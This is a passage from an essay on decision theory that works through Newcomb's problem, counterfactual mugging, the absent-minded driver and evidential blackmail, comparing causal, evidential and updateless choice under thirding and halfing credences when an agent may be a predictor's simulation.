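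Neal's functionalism would rule this out by making the simulation conscious. Cooper and colleagues mention a view that doesn't need the simulation to be conscious. On this view, whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how that thing behaves or functions. If the agent believes that something will act exactly as it does, it should perhaps treat that thing as an exact copy of itself. The disagreement is over what the agent is uncertain about. An agent asking whose experiences these are can rule out anything that has none, but if it is asking where in the world this reasoning is taking place, a prediction run is a possible answer whether or not it is conscious. The second question seems more relevant to decisions, because the effects of the choice depend on where the reasoning takes place.

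An agent who is unsure whether simulations are conscious doesn't have to settle the question. The threshold is so low that a donor should still take one box unless it is almost certain that the prediction run would not be conscious.

### The preferences that the argument needs

Cooper and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by defining a decision problem so that utility depends only on the final outcome and the same utility function applies wherever in the problem the agent is. This definition allows the agent to be devoted to a cause, or to care about a particular real person, provided that every instance has the same person in mind. It also allows both total and average utilitarians, although they would pay different prices for Armstrong's coupon. It excludes any preference whose object changes with the instance that holds it, such as the hedonist's wish for its own pleasure.

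Suppose that Newcomb's problem has the usual prizes and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real. The argument then works as long as the simulated agent gives the real payout more than a thousandth of the weight it would give its own money, so the two instances don't have to agree completely.

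## How credence is divided among copies, and why it matters

With a million dollars in the closed box, a causal agent who cares about the real payout takes one box whether it puts its chance of being the simulation at 1/4 or at 1/3. Halfing and thirding lead to different choices only when the prize is much smaller.

The 75% accurate predictor that Cooper and colleagues describe is a convenient test case. As before, the predictor flips a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the closed box with probability 1/2, and if it lands tails, it bases its prediction on a single simulation of the agent. The closed box holds G dollars when full, and the open box still holds $1,000. Every instance wants the real agent to get as much money as possible.

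### The prize at which each view takes one box

Judged in advance, a policy of one-boxing wins G half the time after heads and always after tails, so it is worth ¾G. A policy of two-boxing wins G half the time after heads and never after tails, but always collects the $1,000, so it is worth ¼G + $1,000. One-boxing is therefore the ex ante optimal policy when G is above $2,000.

An agent that is already in front of the boxes could be in any of three positions.

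| Instance | Credence under thirding | Credence under halfing | What one-boxing causes, compared with two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, after heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | −$1,000 |
| Real, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated, after tails | 1/3 | 1/4 | +G |

A causal agent weights the last column by its credences:

CDT with thirding: ⅓ × G − ⅔ × $1,000 = (G − $2,000)/3

CDT with halfing: ¼ × G − ¾ × $1,000 = (G − $3,000)/4

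An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about what any other instance chooses. If the coin landed tails, one-boxing goes with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one, so one-boxing is better by G − $1,000. If the coin landed heads, one-boxing is worse by $1,000. It doesn't matter to this agent which of the two tails instances it is, only how likely tails is. Its credence in tails is 1/2 under halfing and 2/3 under thirding:

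EDT with halfing: ½ × (G − $1,000) − ½ × $1,000 = G/2 − $1,000

EDT with thirding: ⅔ × (G − $1,000) − ⅓ × $1,000 = 2G/3 − $1,000

| Way of choosing | Expected gain from one-boxing | Takes one box when G is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal policy | G/2 − $1,000 | $2,000 |
| CDT with thirding | (G − $2,000)/3 | $2,000 |
| CDT with halfing | (G − $3,000)/4 | $3,000 |
| EDT with halfing | G/2 − $1,000 | $2,000 |
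| EDT with thirding | 2G/3 − $1,000 | $1,500 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer follow the ex ante optimal policy, while the causal halfer and the evidential thirder err in opposite directions. If G is $2,500, a causal halfer takes both boxes, for an expected payoff of $1,625 instead of the $1,875 expected from one-boxing. If G is $1,800, an evidential thirder takes one box, for an expected payoff of $1,350 instead of the $1,450 expected from two-boxing.

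### Where the two errors come from

In 1,000 rounds of the game, with 500 heads and 500 tails, real agents make 1,000 choices and simulated agents make 500. An agent that counts the effects of each choice separately should therefore give the simulated position half the weight of the real one. Thirding does this, with a credence of 1/3 in being simulated and 2/3 in being real. Halfing assigns 1/4 and 3/4, which gives the simulated position only a third of the weight of the real one. A causal halfer therefore gives too little weight to the only position in which its choice can fill the box, and needs a larger prize than a thirder does to one-box.

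The evidential thirder counts the copies twice. Its credence in tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because there are two instances after tails. It then assumes that the other tails instance will choose as it does, and credits its own choice with the combined effect of both. Over the 1,000 rounds, the combined effect of G − $1,000 occurs 500 times, but each of the 1,000 tails instances counts it in full, while each heads instance counts its loss of $1,000 once. A prize of $1,500 is enough to balance the two totals.

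An evidential agent who uses halfing avoids this. Halfing splits the probability of tails between the two instances, but under EDT each instance counts the effect of both, so the two cancel out. CDT with thirding reaches the same threshold because each instance counts only its own effect, but thirding gives more credence to the world with more instances.

The pattern also appears in bets on the coin in the Sleeping Beauty problem. In an example from the blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a bet costs Beauty $40 and pays $100 if the coin landed heads. If the researchers offer it at every waking and Beauty always accepts, she gains $60 after heads and loses $80 after tails, so she should refuse. But a causal halfer accepts, because she counts only the bet in front of her and expects to gain $10 from it. If the price is $30 instead, always accepting gains Beauty $70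 after heads and loses her $60 after tails, so she should accept. But an evidential thirder wrongly refuses, because she counts both tails bets, as an evidential halfer would, and also weights their combined loss by 2/3.

Both errors grow with the number of copies. Suppose that on tails the predictor runs k simulations and follows one of them, chosen at random. The predictor is as accurate as before, and the ex ante threshold is still $2,000. The threshold for CDT with thirding is also still $2,000, because the agent is more likely to be a simulation but each simulation is less likely to be the one the predictor follows. For CDT with halfing the threshold is $1,000 × (k + 2), because the agent's credence in being simulated never exceeds 1/2, while the effect of each simulated choice shrinks as k grows. With nine simulations the causal halfer needs a prize above $11,000, and with a thousand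 it would take both boxes even for the usual million. For EDT with thirding the threshold falls towards $1,000 as k grows. The advice of the two mismatched combinations thus depends on the number of simulations, which makes no difference to anybody's winnings. Cooper and colleagues point out that one can add a simulation that the predictor ignores to a model without changing which policies CDT with thirding allows.

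Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argued that causal decision theorists should favour thirding as their rule for self-locating belief, and evidential decision theorists should favour halfing. The chapter containing the argument, "Putting a Value on Beauty", appeared separately in 2010 and is the usual reference. Briggs argues partly from bets and partly from scoring rules, which penalise a credence for its distance from the truth. If the penalty is the square of that distance and Beauty wants the lowest expected total penalty over all her wakings, her credence in heads should be 1/3, because an error after tails is penalised twice. If she wants the lowest expected average penalty per waking, it should be 1/2. The scoring rule alone doesn't determine whether she should add or average the penalties, just as the coin alone doesn't determine whether she should count one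 bet or two.

### Every optimal policy is ratifiable under thirding

The match between CDT with thirding and the ex ante optimal policy in this example follows from a general result that Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) proved in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. The paper, written by economists, is about decision-makers with imperfect recall, who lose information they once had. An absent-minded decision-maker cannot even tell whether it has already faced its current decision. An agent who may be a simulation is in much the same position, since it doesn't know whether this is the choice that fills the box or the later one, and the real instance has no memory of what the simulated instance did.

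A policy is ratifiable if no single instance would gain by deviating from it, given that it expects every other instance to follow it. Policies can involve chance, such as one-boxing with probability 0.7, and each instance then randomises separately. Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem, in the terms used here, is that if all the instances are exact copies, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for CDT with thirding. (Predictors that resemble the agent without copying it need a different treatment.)

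The proof looks at small changes. Suppose every instance one-boxes with probability p, and the agent considers a policy that raises p by a tiny amount ε. At each instance, there is then a chance of ε that the agent one-boxes where it would otherwise have two-boxed. The chance that this happens at two instances in the same round is of the order of ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. So the change in ex ante value is, to a very good approximation, the sum of what would happen if one instance at a time deviated while the others stuck to the old policy. That is exactly how a causal agent evaluates a deviation. In this sum, the expected number of instances at each position sets the weight of that position, and dividing these weights by their total gives the thirding credences. Therefore:

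slope of ex ante value at p = expected number of instances × causal advantage of one-boxing, with thirding credences

If a policy is not ratifiable, some instance would do better, causally, by replacing one of the acts that the policy may select. The ex ante value then has a positive slope in the direction of the better act, so a small shift towards that act would raise it, and the policy was not optimal. This holds for any number of acts.

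In the coin example, the ex ante value of one-boxing with probability p is G/4 + $1,000 + p × (G/2 − $1,000), so its slope in p is G/2 − $1,000. The expected number of instances is 3/2, and the causal advantage under thirding is (G − $2,000)/3. Their product equals the slope. This match is not guaranteed for a causal halfer, because halfing credences are not proportional to the expected numbers of instances.

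### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's own illustration is a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two intersections look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

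If he can't randomise, his best plan is never to exit, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting would be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He now wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an intersection. But if he concludes that he is the sort of driver who exits, he must be at the first intersection, where he should continue.

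Randomising improves the plan. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, its value is

p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Does he still want to follow this plan on the road? He always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so his thirding credence in being at the first is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He expects to follow the plan at any other intersection. His two options are then worth:

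exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

continue now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Neither exiting nor continuing is better, so he can't gain by deviating and the plan is ratifiable. Under halfing, the plan is not ratifiable. His credence in being at the first intersection would be 2/3, which makes exiting worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a causal halfer would want to continue for certain. The policy a causal halfer can stick to is continuing with probability about 0.74. Its ex ante value is about 1.32, slightly less than the best plan's 4/3.

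All of this depends on the driver treating his other decision as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who assumes he will use the probability he chooses now at the next intersection too. With thirding credences, the only plan he can stick to is exiting with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 in advance. He makes a mistake much like the evidential thirder's. Continuing past the second exit loses him 3, because he gets the motel instead of home. At the first intersection, he counts this loss as a consequence of the probability he is choosing, since he will use it again later. He counts the same loss again at the second intersection, so he exits too often.

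Piccione and Rubinstein found both assumptions about the other decision intuitive in some ways but neither valid everywhere, and they claimed no firm view about how to resolve the paradox. They also raised a doubt about the credences. In the statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, the agent assigns probabilities to states of the world that its actions do not affect. "I am at the second intersection" is not such a state, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first. The doubt does not arise in the coin version of Newcomb's problem, because the number of instances is the same whatever the agent chooses.

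Another limit of the theorem is that it shows only that CDT permits the best plan, not that CDT recommends it. At an intersection, the driver who expects himself to follow the best plan is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so CDT permits him either to randomise as planned or to exit with certainty. He has a reason to prefer the planned probabilities only if he looks at the policy as a whole.

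### From CDT to EDT

Taylor's 2016 proof of the same result covers agents who may see different things at different points but remember none of them, which is a natural way to describe an agent that a predictor simulates in several situations. In the discussion of her proof, a reader extended it to EDT with halfing. Halfing divides each world's probability equally among the copies in it, and EDT sets the choice of all those copies at once, so the number of copies cancels out, as in the coin example.

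This form of halfing is called double halfing. A double halfer who learns something new keeps the relative prior probabilities of all the worlds in which some instance learns it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a double halfer still gives heads a credence of 1/2 after being told that it is Monday, while the other kind of halfer moves to 2/3.

A policy is stable, or ratifiable, if the agent doesn't want to change what it does on the basis of what it currently sees. An EDT agent considers changing its act at every instance that sees the same thing, while a CDT agent considers changing it at one instance only. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) described exactly which policies are stable for CDT with thirding. As Cooper and colleagues restate the result, a policy is stable in this way if and only if no small shift towards any act has a positive slope in ex ante value. Oesterheld and Conitzer also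 showed that every ex ante optimal policy is stable for EDT with double halfing, and that every policy stable for EDT with double halfing is also stable for CDT with thirding. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves both of these inclusions again.

CDT and EDT can differ here only if the agent may face the same decision, with the same information, more than once in a single history. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) states that without this repetition, called absent-mindedness, the two theories' stable policies coincide. A predictor that simulates the agent and then presents it with the real boxes creates such repetition.

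### Ratifiable policies that are far from optimal

The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because a ratifiable policy need not be a good one. Suppose a cautious predictor always runs two simulations and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if both simulated agents one-box. There is no coin and no uncertainty about how many instances exist, so thirding and halfing agree that each of the three instances has a credence of 1/3. If every instance one-boxes with probability p, the ex ante value is

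p² × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and always two-boxing is worth $1,000. Yet a causal agent who expects the other instances to two-box has no reason to one-box. If the agent is one of the simulations, one-boxing achieves nothing, because the other simulation's choice keeps the box empty. If it is real, one-boxing costs $1,000. The agent therefore expects to lose about $333 by one-boxing, even though it thinks it is twice as likely to be simulated as real.

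An agent who expects the others to one-box finds that one-boxing is better by about $666,333, so always one-boxing is ratifiable too. A third ratifiable policy is to one-box with probability 1/2000. At that probability the two acts have equal causal value, so no instance would gain by deviating. The policy's ex ante value is $999.75, the lowest of any policy in the problem. The slope of ex ante value is zero there, as the theorem requires, but at a minimum rather than a maximum.

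A small change in credence can overturn the two-boxing policy. A causal agent should one-box if its credence that the other simulation one-boxes is even slightly above 1 in 2,000, and if all the instances reason this way, they will all get the million. A smaller prize requires a higher credence. If the prize were $2,500, one-boxing would still be the better policy, but the agent would need a credence above 1/5. An agent who knows that it and its copies always two-box can't hold the required credence without ignoring its evidence.

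The possibility of being a simulation can help CDT only to a limited extent. In the version with one simulation, the simulated choice alone determines whether the box is full, so the effects of different instances add up. The ex ante value is therefore linear in p, and a causal thirder who improves its choices one at a time can't get stuck below the best policy. When the effect of one instance depends on what another does, the copies have a coordination problem, and CDT gives them no basis for expecting one solution rather than another.

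An evidential agent abandons the two-boxing policy in this example because it evaluates a change in all three choices together. But EDT can also sustain a two-boxing policy. Suppose that one simulated room is red and the other is blue, and that the predictor tosses a coin to choose the colour of the real room. The predictor still fills the box only if both simulated agents one-box, and the current policy is to two-box in both colours. If an evidential agent in a red room takes its choice as evidence only about other red rooms, it expects the blue simulation to two-box and leave the box empty, so it two-boxes too.

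The agent might reply that the colour is irrelevant, and treat its choice in red as evidence about its choice in blue. That would help here, but Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, shows that evidential agents who reason this way across different but symmetric situations can accept bets that are sure to lose money, whether they are halfers or thirders.

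Tewolde and colleagues give a single game that separates all three standards. The player chooses among L, C and R at a first decision, which may come up twice, and between X and Y at a second. The ex ante value of a policy is

5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y)

The player earns 5 only by choosing L on one visit to the first decision and R on the other, and then X. The policy "always C, then X" is worth 0, but a causal agent can't improve it, since a single deviation never produces both L and R. An evidential agent can improve it by switching to an even mixture of L and R on both visits. The policy "always R, then Y" is worth 1, and an evidential agent can't improve it either, because that requires changing both decisions. The best policy, an even mixture of L and R followed by X, is worth 5/4.

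### Why the agent can't simply pick the best ratifiable policy

A defender of CDT might add a rule that an agent with several ratifiable policies should follow the one with the highest ex ante value. But every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable, so this rule always selects an ex ante optimal policy. An agent that follows it chooses by comparing policies in advance, and uses CDT only to check that the chosen policy is ratifiable.

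The rule is also hard to carry out. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This holds even for games with a single kind of decision and only three moves in any history. Deciding whether a ratifiable policy exists that is worth at least a given amount is also NP-hard.

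Finding any one ratifiable policy is probably easier. Tewolde and colleagues prove that CDT with thirding allows exactly the policies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Roughly, expected utility does not slope upward in any allowed direction from such a policy, so an agent can search for one by repeatedly moving uphill. For a wide class of games, finding an approximately ratifiable policy is as hard as any problem in a class called continuous local search. These problems may still be difficult, but they are not NP-hard unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) similarly shows that, under standard assumptions, causally stable policies are generally easier to find than evidentially stable ones in games with several players. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert,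 Marple and Shoham, 2018) had extended Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to such games and shown that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of this kind.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 61 test problems, some of which model an AI agent that cannot tell whether it is in a simulated test or in real use. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy finished only on tiny problems, while methods that look only for a ratifiable policy handled much larger ones. The best of these methods, a family called regret matching, did at least as well as ordinary hill-climbing and often found policies with a higher value, probably because different methods settle on different ratifiable policies, some better than others.

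An agent with limited time can therefore narrow its search to policies that are ratifiable under CDT with thirding without excluding the best policy. However, an agent that reasons causally from an arbitrary starting point may not arrive at that policy.

### Whether good decisions can settle the credences

The coin example makes thirding look like the right choice for a causal agent, because a causal thirder wins more than a causal halfer. Briggs argues in this way, using the decision theory to support the beliefs. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, is more cautious. He shows that in additive games, where each decision contributes separately to the total payoff, a causal thirder always maximises ex ante expected winnings and a causal halfer sometimes does not. This result covers the coin example but not the game with two simulations, which is not additive.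 But he warns that agents can make odd choices for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, and he concludes that his result does not necessarily settle which beliefs are correct.

Defenders of CDT have a particular reason to share this caution. They deny that a person in Newcomb's problem should one-box merely because one-boxers do better on average. If they adopt thirding merely because thirders do better on average, they rely on the standard they rejected. They can consistently accept thirding only if there is some other reason to believe it, such as Elga's argument about Monday and the coin not yet tossed.

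Philosophers are still looking for such reasons. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) supposes that Beauty dreams before the researchers wake her. He argues against halfers who raise their credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, and he claims to use only principles they accept. While dreaming, Beauty gives heads a credence of 1/2. She then learns that the researchers have woken her today, which they are more likely to do after tails, so her credence in heads falls below 1/2. With two further assumptions about her credences while dreaming, it falls to exactly 1/3. Ackermans also answers a defence of halfing that appeared in 2025.

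A causal agent who is unsure whether thirding or halfing is right can average the credences the two rules give. If it weights them equally, its credence in being the simulation is 7/24, and it takes one box when the prize is above about $2,429.

The forum post *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* argues, more radically, that there is no correct credence. Its reasoning is that "I" is a basic notion and can't be defined as a random member of a group of similar observers, so the probability that I am a particular member is ill-defined. The post also objects to inferring such probabilities from the decisions that would be best for the whole group, because a question about the group's total winnings is not a question about me.

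If this is right, a causal agent can't carry out the calculation that led it to take one box. It can still say that the coin has a 1/2 chance of landing tails and that a simulation then exists, but not how likely it is to be that simulation, so neither act has an expected causal value. The post's author concludes that two-boxing is completely rational when the problem is stated from the agent's own perspective. The missing probability doesn't establish this, since having no credence is different from having a credence of zero. One-boxing has better effects if the agent is simulated and two-boxing does if it is real, so two-boxing isn't better in every case. An agent who accepted only that its chance of being simulated was above 1/1001 would still have a reason to one-box for a million dollars.

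The author also relies on the claim that analysing a person is incompatible with treating that person as a decision-maker. If the problem describes how the predictor analyses you, you make no decision and just produce an output. If you do make a decision, you have to regard it as unpredictable, and the predictor's success is only a statistical fact about past players. That may be a fair description of a predictor who always guesses "one box" because most people take one, but it fits badly with a predictor who runs simulations. An agent can know, without first predicting its choice, that a choice made inside a prediction run would fill the box.

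Someone who rejects self-locating probabilities can still evaluate policies. The only probability used in the ex ante threshold of $2,000 is the coin's, and Armstrong's method of pricing Beauty's coupon also avoids self-locating probabilities. But both methods calculate what happens when all the copies choose alike, which goes beyond the causal effects of a single act. Without some credence that it is the simulation, an agent cannot use CDT to justify taking one box, though it can still justify that choice as a policy.

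## When the agent has already seen the result: how close it comes to updateless choice

A causal agent that takes one box because it may be a simulation could be choosing more like an evidential agent or more like an updateless one. The two differ in problems where the agent learns something before it chooses, so we can use those problems to tell which it resembles.

### Paying after the coin has landed

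Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines an honest predictor who tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You first hear of the game when the predictor tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for the money, so you have had no chance to commit to paying. You will never play again.

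Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But an agent who is sure that the coin landed tails only loses $100 by paying. CDT and EDT agents would both refuse, because paying would neither cause the coin to have landed heads nor be evidence that it did, while an updateless agent would pay.

Now suppose that the predictor makes its forecast by simulation, and runs the simulation only after heads. It wants to know what you would do after tails, so it tells the simulated you that the coin landed tails. There is then one instance after heads and one after tails, and both hear the same announcement. Thirding and halfing agree that you should give each a credence of 1/2. If you are the simulation, paying causes the predictor to hand over $10,000, so for a causal agent who cares about the real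 payout, paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

This is exactly the ex ante figure. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses the same argument to recommend paying when the reward is $1,000,000.

The agent takes the announcement into account and learns that it is an instance that hears "tails", but such an instance exists whether the coin lands heads or tails. Disputes about counterfactual mugging are usually about whether a gain in a world you know isn't actual can be a reason to pay. This agent doesn't need to settle that question, because for all it knows, the coin landed heads and it is a simulation whose answer is about to earn the real person $10,000.

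The predictor might instead run its simulation before every toss. The simulated instance then exists however the coin lands, and the real agent faces the request only half the time.

| Instance | Expected number | Credence under thirding | What paying causes, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, before the toss | 1 | 2/3 | +$5,000 |
| Real, after tails | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$100 |

Paying is now worth ⅔ × $5,000 − ⅓ × $100 = $3,300 to each instance. The expected number of instances is 1.5, and 1.5 × $3,300 is again $4,950, as the theorem about thirding requires. With either timing, a causal thirder pays if the reward is above $100, which is also the ex ante threshold.

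Halfing gives a different threshold when the simulation comes first. A halfer assigns credence 1/2 to being the simulation before the coin lands heads, 1/4 to being the simulation before it lands tails, and 1/4 to being real. A causal halfer therefore pays whenever the reward is above $50. If the reward is $80, the halfer expects to gain $15 by paying, although a policy of paying loses $10 on average. Halfing thus makes a causal agent too willing to pay here, whereas it made the agent too reluctant to one-box in the coin version of Newcomb's problem.

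One of Nesov's readers imagined a rival predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone it forecasts would refuse to pay. If the rival also uses simulations, it still matters when the first predictor is standing in front of you, because you may be in one of the rival's simulations and the predictor you see may be an imitation. Suppose the first predictor simulates only after heads, and your credence in being the rival's simulation is p. Paying is better if (1 − p) × $4,950 is more than p × $10,000, so p must be below about 33%. The ex ante comparison gives the same threshold if p is also the prior probability of the rival's game.

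In a symmetrical version, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and adds $10,000 if it forecasts that you would have paid after the opposite result. People who always pay finish $9,900 ahead either way, while people who always refuse get nothing. A causal agent who is certain that it is real still refuses, because it can't affect a forecast the predictor has already made. But if the predictor simulates the opposite result, an agent who hears "heads" is equally likely to be the real one after heads or the simulated one after tails. Its expected gain from paying is again $4,950, so it pays.

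### Newcomb's problem with both boxes visible

An agent that can see inside both boxes and is sure it is not a simulation takes both when it sees the million, whether it follows CDT or EDT.

Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by showing a simulated agent a full box. An agent who expects to one-box on seeing the million should think it equally likely to be simulated or real, since both instances see a full box. If the simulated agent took both boxes, the real one would find the second box empty and take the $1,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore

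½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000

An agent who expects to two-box on seeing the million has an even stronger reason to change its mind. Under this policy, the real box is always empty, so only the simulation ever sees the million. The agent should therefore be certain that it is simulated, and a simulated agent who cares about the real payout should one-box. One-boxing at a full box is thus the only ratifiable choice, under both thirding and halfing.

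Dawn Drescher's *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* compares several other tests the predictor could run. The predictor might show the simulated agent a full box, an empty one, or each in turn. If it shows both, it needs a rule for agents who one-box when they see one and two-box when they see the other.

| What the predictor tests | Best policy in advance | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Full box only | One-box if full | $1,000,000 |
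| Empty box only | Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $1,001,000 |
| Both, leaving the box empty after mixed answers | One-box at both displays | $1,000,000 |
| Both, filling the box after mixed answers | Two-box if full, one-box if empty | $1,001,000 |

Even an updateless agent should take both boxes in two of these four cases. If the predictor simulates the agent seeing only an empty box, an agent who sees the million can't be in a simulation and loses nothing by taking the extra $1,000. An agent who sees an empty box should leave the $1,000, because it may be the simulation whose choice determines whether the real box is filled. A causal agent also follows the best policy here, while still taking into account what it sees.

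With two tests, the best policy is still ratifiable, but other policies may be too. If mixed answers leave the box empty, an agent who expects to two-box at both displays gains nothing by switching to one-boxing at just one of them. The same coordination problem arose with the predictor who required two simulated agents to one-box.

Drescher puts the credence in being simulated at 2/3 when the predictor runs both tests, which is correct before the agent looks at the boxes. If an agent who one-boxes at both displays then sees the million, it should lower its credence to 1/2, because it can rule out being the simulation with the empty box. The credence is also 1/2 if the predictor runs the second test only when the first choice doesn't match the display.

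Drescher concludes that simulation uncertainty lets both CDT and EDT agents one-box, but is unsure whether the agent must first realise that it will make the same choice at every stage. A CDT agent doesn't need this assumption if there is only a single test with the full box, because whatever it expects the other instance to do, its credence in being simulated is at least 1/2, and one-boxing in the simulation is worth at least $999,000.

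### Evidential blackmail

In both of these problems, CDT and EDT initially recommend the same choice, and simulation uncertainty changes that recommendation. Evidential blackmail, also known as XOR blackmail, is a useful further test because CDT and EDT initially disagree.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that you have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor knows whether you have them. It sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if either you have termites or you would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The letter explains all this, and you have just read it.

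People who would pay receive the letter only when they have no termites, and people who would refuse receive it only when they do. The policy doesn't affect whether someone has termites, so both groups lose an average of $10,000 to them, but payers also lose $1,000 in 99% of cases. Judged in advance, refusing is therefore better by $990 on average. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying doesn't remove termites. EDT recommends paying if you are sure the letter is real, because paying would then prove that you have no termites and refusing would prove that you do.

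A causal agent that might be a simulation still refuses to pay here, so that possibility doesn't make CDT more like EDT. If the agent is real, it loses $1,000 by paying. If it is simulated, it can only influence whether the predictor sends the real letter, and making the letter more likely never helps the real agent.

EDT's recommendation is the one that changes. Treutlein's argument about agents who don't yet know their position in the thought experiment applies here. Whether or not you have termites, the predictor must find out how you would respond to the letter, so it shows the letter to a simulated you. Reading the letter therefore doesn't rule out either possibility. Under halfing, your credence in termites stays at 1% whether you pay or refuse. Refusing is better by $990, just as it was before you saw the letter, so an evidential halfer refuses.

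This result depends on halfing. Under thirding, your credence in termites depends on the number of instances of you, which depends on what you do. If you pay, there are two instances when you have no termites and one when you do, so your credence in termites is about 0.5%. If you refuse, it is about 2%. An evidential thirder expects to lose about $6,020 by paying and $19,802 by refusing, so it still pays. As before, combining EDT with thirding counts the instances twice.

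Treutlein's phrase "more updateless" fits these results better than "more evidential" would. In counterfactual mugging and with visible boxes, simulation uncertainty leads both CDT and EDT to recommend a choice that neither would otherwise recommend. In evidential blackmail, it changes EDT's recommendation but not CDT's, and both then agree with updateless choice.

However, a causal agent can still give in to an ordinary threat. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens to do $10,000 of damage, and approaches only people whose simulations pay. The best policy is to refuse, because the blackmailer then stays away. But an agent that expects to pay and hears the threat thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real. Refusing would save the real agent $1,000 if the agent hearing the threat is simulated, but cost an extra $9,000 if it is real, for an average loss of $4,000. Paying is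 therefore ratifiable. Refusing is too, because an agent that expects to refuse can hear the threat only in a simulation, where refusing is better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives updateless CDT as a solution to a similar problem, counterfactual blackmail. An agent that compares whole policies would refuse, whereas one that evaluates single acts may keep paying.

### An updater whose evidence leaves the question open

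Unlike an updateless agent, the agent updates on everything it observes, ruling out each possible instance that would have observed something else. It then chooses the act whose effects are best on average across the remaining instances. If its policy in this situation affects the outcome only through exact copies with the same evidence, the ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal thirder. Cooper and colleagues show that this theorem applies separately to each observation the agent might make, with its behaviour after every other observation held fixed.

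The agent's reasons still differ from those of an updateless agent. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes choosing updatelessly as doing something that, to a first approximation, one currently judges to be bad. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a family of theories that recommend updateless choice.) A causal agent who pays in counterfactual mugging does so because it currently judges paying to be good. If it became certain that the coin had landed tails, it would keep its $100.

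This makes things easier for the causal agent in one respect, because it needs only its present beliefs about how the predictor works. It can hear of the game for the first time when the predictor asks for the money. An updateless agent does whatever would have seemed wisest beforehand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this only makes sense if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Real agents have to think of new possibilities as they go along.

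An evidential agent can also reach updateless choice without a predictor's simulation, according to an argument in *EDT with updating double counts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Suppose the agent updates by ruling out only the worlds in which nobody has its evidence. If the world is large and random enough, somebody sees a full box and somebody else sees an empty one, whatever policy the agent follows. The agent's observation then rules out almost nothing, so it chooses as it would have before seeing the result. This doesn't help a causal agent, because its act doesn't cause its distant copies' choices.

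### Knowledge that rules out being simulated

Causal and updateless agents part ways when the forecast depends on how the agent would choose, but not through any instance that shares its evidence. A predictor who works from genes or statistics is the plainest case. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, a DNA test identifies 75% of people who would pay as payers, along with 25% of those who would refuse. Judged in advance, and counting everything that depends on the policy, paying is better by

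½ × (0.75 − 0.25) × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $2,450

Updateless choice therefore recommends paying. But nobody has simulated the agent, so it can believe the announcement that the coin landed tails, and CDT and EDT both recommend refusing.

*Embedded Agency* describes a more familiar situation with the same structure. Alice is dealt a high or low card, which she may show to Bob. She does better the less Bob suspects that her card is high. If her card is low, she does best by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a card she hides is high, just by understanding how she thinks. Alice can see her card and has no reason to suspect that she is in a simulation, so if she follows CDT she shows a low card, while an updateless Alice would hide it.

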